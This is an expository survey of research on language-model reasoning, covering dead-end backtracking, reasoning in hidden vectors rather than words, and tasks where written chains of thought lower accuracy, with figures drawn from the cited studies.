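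Another experiment suggests where reasoning models' backtracking may come from. The models trained on edited routes had never seen a route enter a dead end and come back out, but they occasionally did this themselves after a wrong turn. The researchers collected each model's own valid answers, including these recoveries, and trained it on them. After four rounds, the share of valid routes from a model for three-stage networks had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%, and its chains had become longer. Rewarding valid routes was enough to make rare backtracking common, at least in a very small model on an artificial task.

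### What abandoned branches leave behind

On these networks a model has to learn to explore dead ends, because it cannot identify them in advance. On ordinary questions, however, an attempt with many dead ends is usually less likely to be correct. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected traces from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 16 attempts per question.

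To map a trace as a graph, they gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, and asked for a description in Graphviz, a standard language for drawing diagrams. Each step became a node, with arrows to the steps that followed from it, and Claude colored the nodes that belonged to abandoned attempts. From this they computed the Failed-Step Fraction:

FSF = abandoned nodes / all nodes

If a model abandons two attempts of three nodes each in a 20-node trace, the trace's FSF is 0.3. "Failed" means only that the model gave up on the attempt, so a trace that reaches a wrong answer without any abandoned attempts has an FSF of 0.

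Hard questions produce both more dead ends and more wrong answers, so the two would be correlated even if dead ends were harmless. The researchers therefore compared only traces that the same model had written for the same question. Shorter traces and traces with less rechecking tended to be right more often, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it rechecked more. FSF was the most consistent of the three measures. For all ten models and both sets of questions, traces with a lower FSF were more likely to reach a correct answer. How early the first failed attempt came in the trace made no difference.

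They also used FSF to choose among answers. For each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, they sampled 64 traces per model and took the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. Accuracy was about 5 to 13 percentage points higher than with a random choice. Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, which seems wrong. A trace may have a low FSF simply because the model happened to start with the right idea. They compared FSF with random choice, length and rechecking, but not with a majority vote among the 64 answers, the obvious alternative.

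A second experiment comes much closer to showing a cause. It used 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, each cut off right after an abandoned branch. The model continued each trace eight times from that point, and also continued from versions with the branch deleted or replaced by a short summary.

| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
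| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The percentages are the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. Deleting a branch that the model had already abandoned raised this share by 8 to 14 points. Replacing it with a summary worked nearly as well in three of the four rows, so information about the failure did little harm. The full text of the attempt did more harm and pulled later reasoning off course, presumably because the model kept attending to it.

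The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Some abandoned branches probably help, for instance by ruling something out. Harmful branches will be more common in traces that went wrong, so the table likely overstates the harm done by an average abandoned branch.

The program in Tree of Thoughts can leave a bad branch out of the next prompt, but when a model searches within one trace, all its failed attempts stay in its context.

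### How models and people organize their reasoning

A graph of abandoned steps doesn't show what kind of step each one was. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, classified the steps using 28 elements drawn from cognitive science. Four are properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are ways of supervising one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or judging progress. Seven are ways of organizing material, for example in sequence, in a hierarchy or by cause and effect. The remaining twelve are operations, including checking a result, reasoning forward from known facts, backtracking, and restructuring the problem to see it in a new way.

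GPT-4.1 read 192,212 traces from 18 sources, most of them text models, and scored every element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). For comparison, people recruited online solved 30 problems while thinking aloud, which gave 1,346 transcripts, and 15 of the models solved the same problems. These are some of the average scores on the shared problems, adjusted for length:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
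|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential organization | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Checking a result | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Restructuring the problem | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Models organized their reasoning in sequence 67% more than people did, so by default they proceed step by step, and more visibly than people. But every element people used also appeared in the models' traces, including restructuring, which GPT-4.1 detected more often in models. Part of the gap must come from the format, since people speaking aloud skip much of what they think, while the models wrote everything out. Only awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own abilities and limits were more common in people.

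To describe the order of steps, Li and colleagues linked each element in a trace to the one that followed it, contained it or overlapped it. They then compared the most common sequence of elements with the sequence most strongly associated with success. Models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, doing so in 36% of traces for problems with a set procedure and 45% for problems that called for a diagnosis and a remedy. For both kinds of problem, the successful sequence began with picking out the relevant facts and constraints. The typical successful sequences of people and models shared five of their seven elements.

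In the large collection, backtracking was associated with failure on problems with a set procedure, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. But on the 30 shared problems, models backtracked more in their correct traces. Both findings make sense, because backtracking means that something went wrong and that the model responded to it.

People differed from models most in how they failed. Their incorrect transcripts were much less coherent than their correct ones, with average scores of 1.02 and 1.81, and included remarks such as not being good at this type of problem. The gap for models was only 0.18, so their failed traces were almost as coherent as their successful ones. When a problem had no clear procedure or answer, people focused more on their goals and their own limits, while models did so less.

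Some of these results call for caution because, where a question had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 graded responses against an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On open-ended problems, a "correct" answer was therefore partly one that resembled a language model's. The same caution applies to the last experiment, in which the researchers described the successful sequence in the prompt as advice. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, but weaker models didn't benefit overall. If the grading is sound, a few instructions were enough to get the stronger models to organize their reasoning better than they usually did.

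### Deep tasks and broad tasks

*Let Me Think!* suggests that long traces are indispensable for problems with many steps, but Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found what seems to be the opposite in *Boule or Baguette?*. They built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", each with a formal proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof and then the verdict, and others to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

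The paper's title refers to two shapes of task. A boule, or round loaf, is a broad, shallow task, and a baguette is a deep, narrow one. Depth is the number of steps in a proof, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on broad tasks, while models that answered directly did better on deep ones, in one case by as much as 50 percentage points.

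The models that wrote proofs reached fewer false verdicts. Their main failure was that they often never finished on deep tasks. The proofs came from a depth-first search and included its dead ends, so a model that had learned to write them could keep exploring without reaching a verdict.

Tong and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. The depth the model could handle grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of its width when it wrote a trace, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a longer text. As breadth (the number of separate chains) increased, direct answers generalized worse to longer distances, while answers with a trace stayed accurate.

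The conflict with *Let Me Think!* is smaller than it looks, because a long proof doesn't always mean a long computation. One of the two deep tasks amounts to checking whether a given statement appears in a list. A proof goes through the list item by item, but attention can compare all the items at once. The other task is a version of the pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon may use only certain holes. Its proofs can be exponentially long, yet ordinary matching algorithms quickly determine whether the pigeons fit. In both tasks, the written steps were much longer than the answer required. The networks in *Let Me Think!* have no known shortcut of this kind.

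Tong and colleagues note that their models learned by copying fixed proofs, and that models trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently. Rewarding correct answers should discourage a method that never ends. Their result is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of imposing one long procedure than about written reasoning in general.

### Choosing among small steps

A model that can search doesn't have to build on the last thing it wrote. It can return to any earlier point and continue differently, which contradicts part of the claim that its approach is stepwise. But it may still choose poorly among the possible continuations. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model choose only the first token of each step, such as "Wait" or "So", while a smaller model wrote the rest. Those first tokens made up 2.9% of the text, and average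 accuracy rose by 6.2%.

Choosing the opening words at random instead lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.3 points for one with 7 billion. The small models' own opening words were therefore better than random ones, but worse than those a larger model would have chosen. Ling and colleagues conclude that reasoning models write without foresight. That is too strong, because Haiku represented rhymes internally before it began a line, but their experiment shows how much can depend on one word where the reasoning could take different paths.

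Choosing well among moves is still different from finding a new kind of move. In the Game of 24, every branch of the tree is an arithmetic operation, so searching can't produce anything else. Similarly, a program that searched through domino placements on the chessboard with two missing corners would never find the argument about colors, however long it searched, because coloring the squares isn't a placement. Tree of Thoughts and the small models trained on Countdown or on networks are best described as taking many small steps and choosing among them.

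A reasoning model has no fixed list of moves, so one branch of its search could be a proposal to color the squares. GPT-4.1 found restructuring in models' traces, which suggests that models do write such proposals. This finding doesn't show that the new view of the problem was needed, that it came abruptly, or that the model hadn't remembered it. On a graph of the trace, a switch from placing dominoes to coloring squares would look like any other change of branch.

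## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model that searches in text has to write about its branches one after another. Using words may be the cause, since only a written token carries a result from the model's last layer back to its first. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picks each token from about 50,000, so a token conveys at most 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it has 768 numbers. Latent-reasoning models pass on the hidden state instead of a token, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled test of whether words restrict inference. If words do, these models should infer differently.

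### Feeding hidden states back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works like this:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. The last layer produces a hidden state at the final position. An ordinary model would use this to draw a token. Coconut feeds the hidden state itself into the first layer as the next input.
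3. The model repeats this for a fixed number of passes, such as six, without drawing any tokens.
4. Another marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

The passes still have to run in order, so Coconut removes the words but keeps the sequence.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on worked solutions, then replaced the first written step with vectors, later the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. The training rewarded vectors only for helping the model predict the text that followed, not for matching the deleted text. The gradual replacement was essential. Without it, the model scored 14.4% on the math problems of GSM8K, slightly worse than a model trained to answer directly.

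Looped models, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token, also reason without words. Coconut extends the input by one vector per pass, while a looped model recomputes every position on every pass.

### Many paths in one vector

Suppose a prompt lists the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, G→H and X→Y, and asks whether A leads to H or to Y. A written search might go from A to B, reach dead ends at D and E, return to A, go to C, reach another dead end at F, and finally get to H through G. That search takes seven forward moves, but if the model happened to guess the path A, C, G, H, it would need only three.

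A vector can represent several points at once, as a sum of their individual vectors. It starts with A alone. After one step it represents A, B and C, after two steps everything from A to G, and after three steps H as well. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can do this for any network up to a chosen size. After c steps, its vector is

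t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all points v in V_c

where V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of those points, and u_v is the vector for point v. In the example, H has a weight of 1/√8, or about 0.35, after three steps, and Y has a weight of 0.

In the proof, the first layer copies the start and end of each link to the token that closes the link in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every link whose start it contains and adds the ends of those links. The feedforward part then removes faint traces of other points and evens out the weights of those that remain. To answer, the model checks which of the two candidates the vector contains.

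Reasoning in vectors takes about as many steps as the greatest distance between two points in the network. The best known method for written chains needs on the order of n² tokens for n points, but nobody has proved that written chains need that many. The proof gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, so the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. A real model would have to represent the points in fewer dimensions. Each vector step still extends every path by only one link, so the model searches the paths in parallel but still follows each one step by step.

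To test whether a model would learn this solution in training, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on ProsQA, a puzzle set built by Hao and colleagues. Each puzzle states links such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. On puzzles that needed three or four links, the model was almost always right. Two-layer models that wrote out a chain of thought or answered directly scored about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote out a chain of thought scored 83%. Guessing would score 50%.

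The trained model's attention partly matched the proof. At the first step, links from reachable points received an average attention score of 2.12, and other links received 0.04. By the fourth step, these scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct path received 2.23. So the model explored widely at first and later concentrated on one path.

The written chains in this experiment were at a disadvantage because their training examples showed only shortest paths, with no dead ends. This kind of training failed on Mirtaheri and colleagues' larger networks. A written chain could instead list every point reached so far, but this takes more tokens than the number of steps needed when reasoning in vectors.

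### What vectors and words can each compute

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) extended the comparison beyond networks of links. They treat a problem as a set of operations arranged in levels, where each operation needs only results from earlier levels. A written chain can do one operation per token, so its length depends on the total number of operations. A latent model can do all the operations on a level in one pass, so the number of passes depends only on the number of levels. For example, combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only ten levels.

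The class TCᵏ is like TC0 except that the circuit's depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ passes, Coconut and looped models can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while written chains with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful for the same small number of steps. For yes-or-no questions, this is mainly an advantage in speed, since a written chain of polynomial length can solve everything in P.

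The theorem lets the model's width grow with the problem and allows a different network for each input length. An actual model has a fixed width, which limits how many partial results it can hold at once. A pass through a looped model also takes more arithmetic than writing a token, because it reprocesses the whole input. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, since writing tokens leaves much of the hardware idle.

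They also tested small looped models. These are some of their accuracy figures:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding whether two points are connected | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

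Six loops were enough for the looped model to reach 100% accuracy on the 64 rearrangements. Combining 64 things in pairs also takes six levels, so the model probably combined the rearrangements in parallel, though the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

Written chains have an advantage over latent reasoning in approximate counting. For example, checking every combination of true and false values to count those that satisfy a long logical formula takes too long, but random sampling can give a good estimate. A written chain can sample because the software draws each token at random, whereas the vector steps in latent reasoning are deterministic. Xu and Sato proved that, if some counting problems have fast randomized approximations but no fast deterministic ones, written chains can approximate quantities that latent reasoning cannot. They also had models produce random colorings of a graph.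 The written chains covered the valid colorings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept returning to a small subset.

This advantage comes from the random draw, not from language, so adding random numbers to the vectors would presumably give a latent model the same ability.

### Whether models use the vectors

All this concerns what vectors could do. Trained models may ignore them, and the original Coconut experiments already gave some reason to suspect this. Hao and colleagues ran two controls with the same gradual training. One replaced the vectors with identical "pause" tokens that carry no information from pass to pass, and the other left them out:

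| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answering | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same training, pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same training, no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA, the task meant to show the benefit of parallel search, came from the training schedule. On GSM8K, reasoning in vectors helped, but less than reasoning in words did.

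In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (April 2026) studied Coconut and a later design called CODI. In CODI, one model learns both to write a chain and to produce vectors, and training makes the hidden states of the two modes more alike just before the answer. When they cut the latent phase short, the models' answers on ProsQA and a similar logic dataset almost never changed, even with no vectors at all. Models that wrote their steps needed between 47% and 98% of them across the datasets.

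Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, reason in words first, or reason in vectors first, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, vector reasoning and direct answering scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other. On grade-school arithmetic, vector reasoning ranged from 5.9 points better than direct answering to 2.4 points worse, and written chains beat it by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model might still search when it has the vectors, or while it reads the prompt. But ProsQA scores aren't evidence of such a search if the model gets the same scores without it.

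Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, had reached the harsher verdict that Coconut's vectors are placeholders. Perturbing the vectors hardly changed Coconut's behavior, whereas perturbing written tokens had a clear effect. On biased versions of two question-answering benchmarks, Coconut also consistently relied on quirks of the data. This reliance is worrying, but the insensitivity to perturbation is ambiguous, because a vector that stores information robustly would also withstand a small change. The GSM8K controls also suggest that the vectors contribute something to arithmetic.

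Even there, the benefit doesn't always reappear. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) retrained Coconut from a newer Qwen2.5 base model and got 32.65% on GSM8K, compared with 34.11% for direct answering and 60.50% for a written chain. Vectors worked better in their tests when training tied them to words, as in their own design, which scored 42.22%. That design generates short verbal thoughts while the model reads the question, compresses them into vectors and adds these to the input that follows.

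### Ordinary steps in hidden form

When models do need the vectors, they seem to do much the same arithmetic in them that they would write out. In one problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined, a crossword takes Carmen 10 minutes and a sudoku takes her 5, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. When they decoded successive vectors with the output step that normally produces tokens, they got 30, 40 and 70, which are the results of 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40.

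They searched for complete solutions of this kind among the ten tokens that each vector made most likely. When they also counted numbers from the question, they found a correct worked solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. The rate was 24% to 36% for wrong answers and 2% to 8% for solutions taken from other problems, so the matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

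In another test, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded step changed accordingly. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. This shows that the vectors track the calculation, but not that the answer depends on their contents. Both designs were trained on written solutions, so a model never trained on any might organize its vectors differently.

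Two months earlier, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) had tested dependence more directly and on longer sequences. They trained small CODI models to multiply a running value by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the running value starts at 6. It then becomes 5, the remainder of 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, and finally 21, because 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

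On this two-step version, the intermediate value was readable throughout the latent phase, and the model used it. The researchers took two problems with the same last input but different intermediate values and copied a hidden state from the first into the second. The model then gave the first problem's answer in 90.1% of cases when they copied the state at the marker that opens the latent phase, 80.1% at the first vector, and 0.5% at the fifth. So the model had probably computed the intermediate value while reading the prompt, before it fed back any vector. The early vectors mainly carried the value to the answer.

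With three steps, both intermediate values usually appeared in order. From four steps on, only the last one or two were readable, and allowing up to 20 vectors didn't produce a longer sequence. Whether the model still succeeded depended heavily on the divisor:

| Divisor | Written chain | Direct answering | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
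| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 48 | 100% | 45.6% | 91.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 25.8% | 44.0% |

Liang and Pan explain this by how much earlier information a model can discard without changing the answer. With a divisor of 50, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so the answer no longer depends on which came before. With a prime divisor, different values always stay different, and the answer depends on all the earlier steps. The explanation seems right, and the researchers found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, but it doesn't account for the large gap between the results for 46 and 48, neither of which is prime.

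CODI did better than direct answering for every divisor tested, but it often failed at long calculations that the same small model completed when it wrote out its reasoning. The model still had to work step by step when no shortcut existed, and it was less able to do so without words.

### A search learned without worked solutions

Worked solutions guided the vectors in all the trained Coconut and CODI models so far, which could explain why the vectors resemble written steps. Cheng and Zhang removed this guidance in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (September 2026). They trained five small models from scratch on an extended version of ProsQA. One answered directly, one wrote a proof, one used pause tokens, and two fed six vectors back and learned only from the final answers. One of these two, the bottleneck model, had to answer from the vectors alone because it could no longer read the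 prompt.

The training puzzles needed three to six links and the test puzzles seven to twelve. Most of the models did very well on puzzles of the training length, but on the longer ones the two latent models were clearly the best and the model that wrote proofs was the worst. The latent models' success is surprising because Hao and colleagues had found vectors useless without worked solutions. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the starting model and the puzzles, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

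To test how the bottleneck model solved the puzzles, Cheng and Zhang swapped the ends of two links, which made the other candidate the correct answer. They then copied a vector from the altered puzzle into the original one. Copying an early vector was enough to change the answer if the altered link was close to the start, but only later vectors had this effect if it was further away. The model seems to search outward from the start. It doesn't need one pass per link, since six vectors covered up to twelve links, and it did about as well with five or seven.

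They also found that eight of the model's twenty attention heads and feedforward blocks carry out most of this search. A version that kept only those eight in the vector steps made the same choice as the full model on 90.9% of the longer puzzles. Removing those eight instead reduced agreement to 52.7%, close to chance.

The other models relied on shortcuts. Correct candidates in these puzzles tend to have fewer incoming links, and the models with direct answers or pause tokens used this cue. The number of links at the first fork influenced the model that wrote proofs. Cheng and Zhang trace these cues to how the original ProsQA puzzles were generated. The cues may explain how Coconut could solve ProsQA without its vectors.

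This is the best evidence that feeding back vectors can lead a model to a different method from the one it learns with words. But the written proofs again contained only the shortest path, so the model never learned to explore in text. The experiment also doesn't establish that the vectors hold many paths, as Zhu and colleagues described. Cheng and Zhang cite 2026 studies by Aswal and colleagues and by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, which found similar patterns in models that feed nothing back, and found that the patterns don't always affect the answer.

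The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Cheng and Zhang's had four layers, Liang and Pan's usually had three, and the largest in the other experiments had between one and two billion parameters. Most of the tasks are also artificial, with invented categories or a fixed arithmetic rule. Every link or rule the model needs is in the prompt or the training data, so a latent model can explore many paths at once without ever having to look at a problem in a new way.

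## Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

On arithmetic, the small latent-reasoning models mostly did worse than models that wrote out their steps. On some other tasks, a model does best when it writes nothing before its answer. These tasks are the most direct evidence that written steps can replace another way of inferring, because the same model gets a question right when it answers directly and wrong after writing out its reasoning.

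### Thinking aloud in people

People also do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) searched the psychological literature for such tasks to predict where a chain of thought would harm a model's performance. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed volunteers a 30-second video of a bank robbery. After a 20-minute distraction, some volunteers spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. All the volunteers then tried to pick the robber out of eight faces that fit much the same description. 38% of those who had written a description succeeded, compared with 64% of the others.

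Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and it has replicated well for faces. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that 22 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original delay and found a drop of 16 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when the description came immediately after the video.

Another group of studies uses artificial grammars, which are small networks of points joined by one-way arrows. Each arrow is labeled with a letter, and any route from the entrance to the exit spells a valid string. After seeing some valid strings, people can often tell new valid strings from invalid ones without being able to say how. Arthur Reber reported in 1976 that people did worse when he told them to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues note that only some studies of such instructions find this effect.

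The evidence that thinking aloud hurts performance is weakest for insight problems, where such an effect would matter most to this question. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at logical ones. Fleck and Weisberg found no such harm in 2004 with the candle problem, a well-known insight puzzle. In 2010, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently, and found that thinking aloud hurt performance on insight problems no more than on routine ones. It hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, which fits the results for faces.

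### A grammar that GPT-4o knew but could not state

Liu and colleagues picked six kinds of task on which people do worse when they deliberate, and adapted one representative experiment of each kind for models. They expected models to show the same effect on three of them, because the difficulty seemed to come from the limits of language or from a tendency to generalize. On the other three, the effect seemed to depend on ways people differ from models, such as having a short working memory.

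The grammar task used 100 random grammars. A model saw 15 valid strings from one grammar and had to judge whether a new string was also valid. Half of the new strings were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid string by one letter.

In one case the new string was DGBDQC, and the 15 examples included DGBDC, FDQXDC and FDMQUQC. Every pair of neighboring letters in DGBDQC also occurs in these examples: DG, GB and BD in the first, DQ in the second and QC in the third. This doesn't prove that the string is valid, since the same letter can appear on several arrows, but a model that had learned which letters follow which would tend to accept it, which is the correct answer. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it wrote that all the examples had seven letters, although only six of the 15 do. It then marked every letter of DGBDQC as acceptable in its position, but rejected the string for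 having six letters.

These are some of the scores on all 4,400 problems, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Direct answering | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The paper's headline figure is a larger drop of 36.3 points, measured on 440 of the problems. It compares GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) with the early reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%), so the two conditions also use different models. But the difference between the models can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-4o scored only 62.5% on those problems when it wrote a chain of thought. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighboring letters raised its score with a chain to 68.4%. The loss was smaller with simpler grammars, and for the simplest ones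 GPT-4o was always right with or without a chain.

### Faces, vehicles and apartments

In the face task, a model was shown one face and had to find the same person among five images. All five fit the same description of age, hair, eye color and other features. All six models tested scored lower with a chain of thought, though one model's drop was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

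When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five people who had different descriptions, written reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, more than twice the original drop. The drop should have been smaller if the only problem were that words can't capture small differences between faces. Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect generalizes, but it also suggests that something other than verbal overshadowing contributes to the loss, at least in GPT-4o.

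In the third task, models sorted ten vehicles into two classes over several passes through the list, with feedback after every guess. One feature, such as being built for a cold climate, matched the class for eight of the ten vehicles. The license plate identified each vehicle uniquely, so a model could get everything right by looking up the plate in its earlier feedback. To classify all ten correctly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 2.3 to 6.4. On the first pass, with no feedback to look up, GPT-4o did better when it reasoned first.

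The human effect did not carry over consistently to the other three tasks:

- People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with a chain, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost several points.
- People judge better how far to fill a glass, so that it pours at the same angle as another, if they imagine tilting it. Models did about equally badly with and without a chain.
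- People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they saw for a few seconds each. A model can reread the facts, and where one apartment was clearly best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% with a chain.

Research on human failures is a useful guide to where chain-of-thought reasoning might lower accuracy, but it matters why people fail. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with random selections from 378 comparisons in an earlier survey of chain-of-thought prompting. None of the 100,000 selections had as large an average loss in accuracy.

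### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

These models date from 2024. Tests of newer models use related tasks, not the same grammars. They show that written reasoning can still lower accuracy, but not whether a current model would still lose 20 or 30 points on those grammars.

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that required inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The problems included colored-grid puzzles, lists of numbers and sentences in invented languages. Direct answering was on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than chain of thought and 9.6 points more accurate than Tree of Thoughts. More examples widened the gap. The strongest models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, sometimes did as well with a chain of thought as without one, but seldom did better. Reasoning models did no better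 than ordinary models that answered directly, despite using 40 times as many tokens.

*SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters of a string, found that results differed between models. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with its reasoning mode on, particularly at recognizing palindromes, while the mode made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, was nearly perfect at tasks such as finding the longest string. A drop in accuracy on character tasks is therefore due to how a particular model was trained rather than to written reasoning in general.

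Results on everyday trick questions are similarly mixed. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions, including whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Extended thinking raised the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and that of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%. The changes within categories were much larger. Thinking raised Claude's score by 33.3 points on questions about what someone means in a social situation, but lowered it by 20 points on questions about which part of a sentence a word applies to. GPT-5.4's score fell by 26.7 points on intuitive physics.

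Tang infers that written reasoning can lead models to abandon a correct first answer. That may be true, but the category figures are very unreliable. Each category has only five questions, and although the paper reports ten runs per question, it also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which means three runs. The loss of 26.7 points is then four answers out of 15. The modest overall gain is more reliable than any of the category results.

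Written reasoning has long helped with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), chains of thought helped ChatGPT models avoid such answers on cognitive reflection tests, puzzles in which the first number that comes to mind is wrong. The models still solved most of the puzzles when told to answer as briefly as possible. Whether a chain helps on a trick question probably depends on whether the model's direct answer is the tempting wrong one.

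### Reading "some" and "or"

If someone says that some students passed, listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The sentence would still be true if they had all passed. Similarly, "or" usually suggests "not both". Linguists call such conclusions scalar implicatures. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how reasoning affects them in 40 open and seven closed models. Neither the literal reading nor the implicature is wrong, so they measured which one the model chose, not its accuracy.

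Reasoning led 30 of the 40 open models to interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model drew the everyday conclusion. For GPT-5 and Claude, it compares the highest amount of reasoning tested with the lowest.

| Model | "Some", yes-or-no question | "Or", yes-or-no question | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
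| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

The direction of Claude's result depends on the format of the question, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude understands the words. DeepSeek-V4 interpreted "some" less literally with reasoning, the opposite of what most models did.

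Reasoning also made models better at other inferences about what a speaker means. Qwen3-8B improved by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as replying "I wore gloves" to a question about fingerprints. Written reasoning therefore doesn't make models literal about everything. In these cases, models have to infer the meaning from context, which they can do in written steps.

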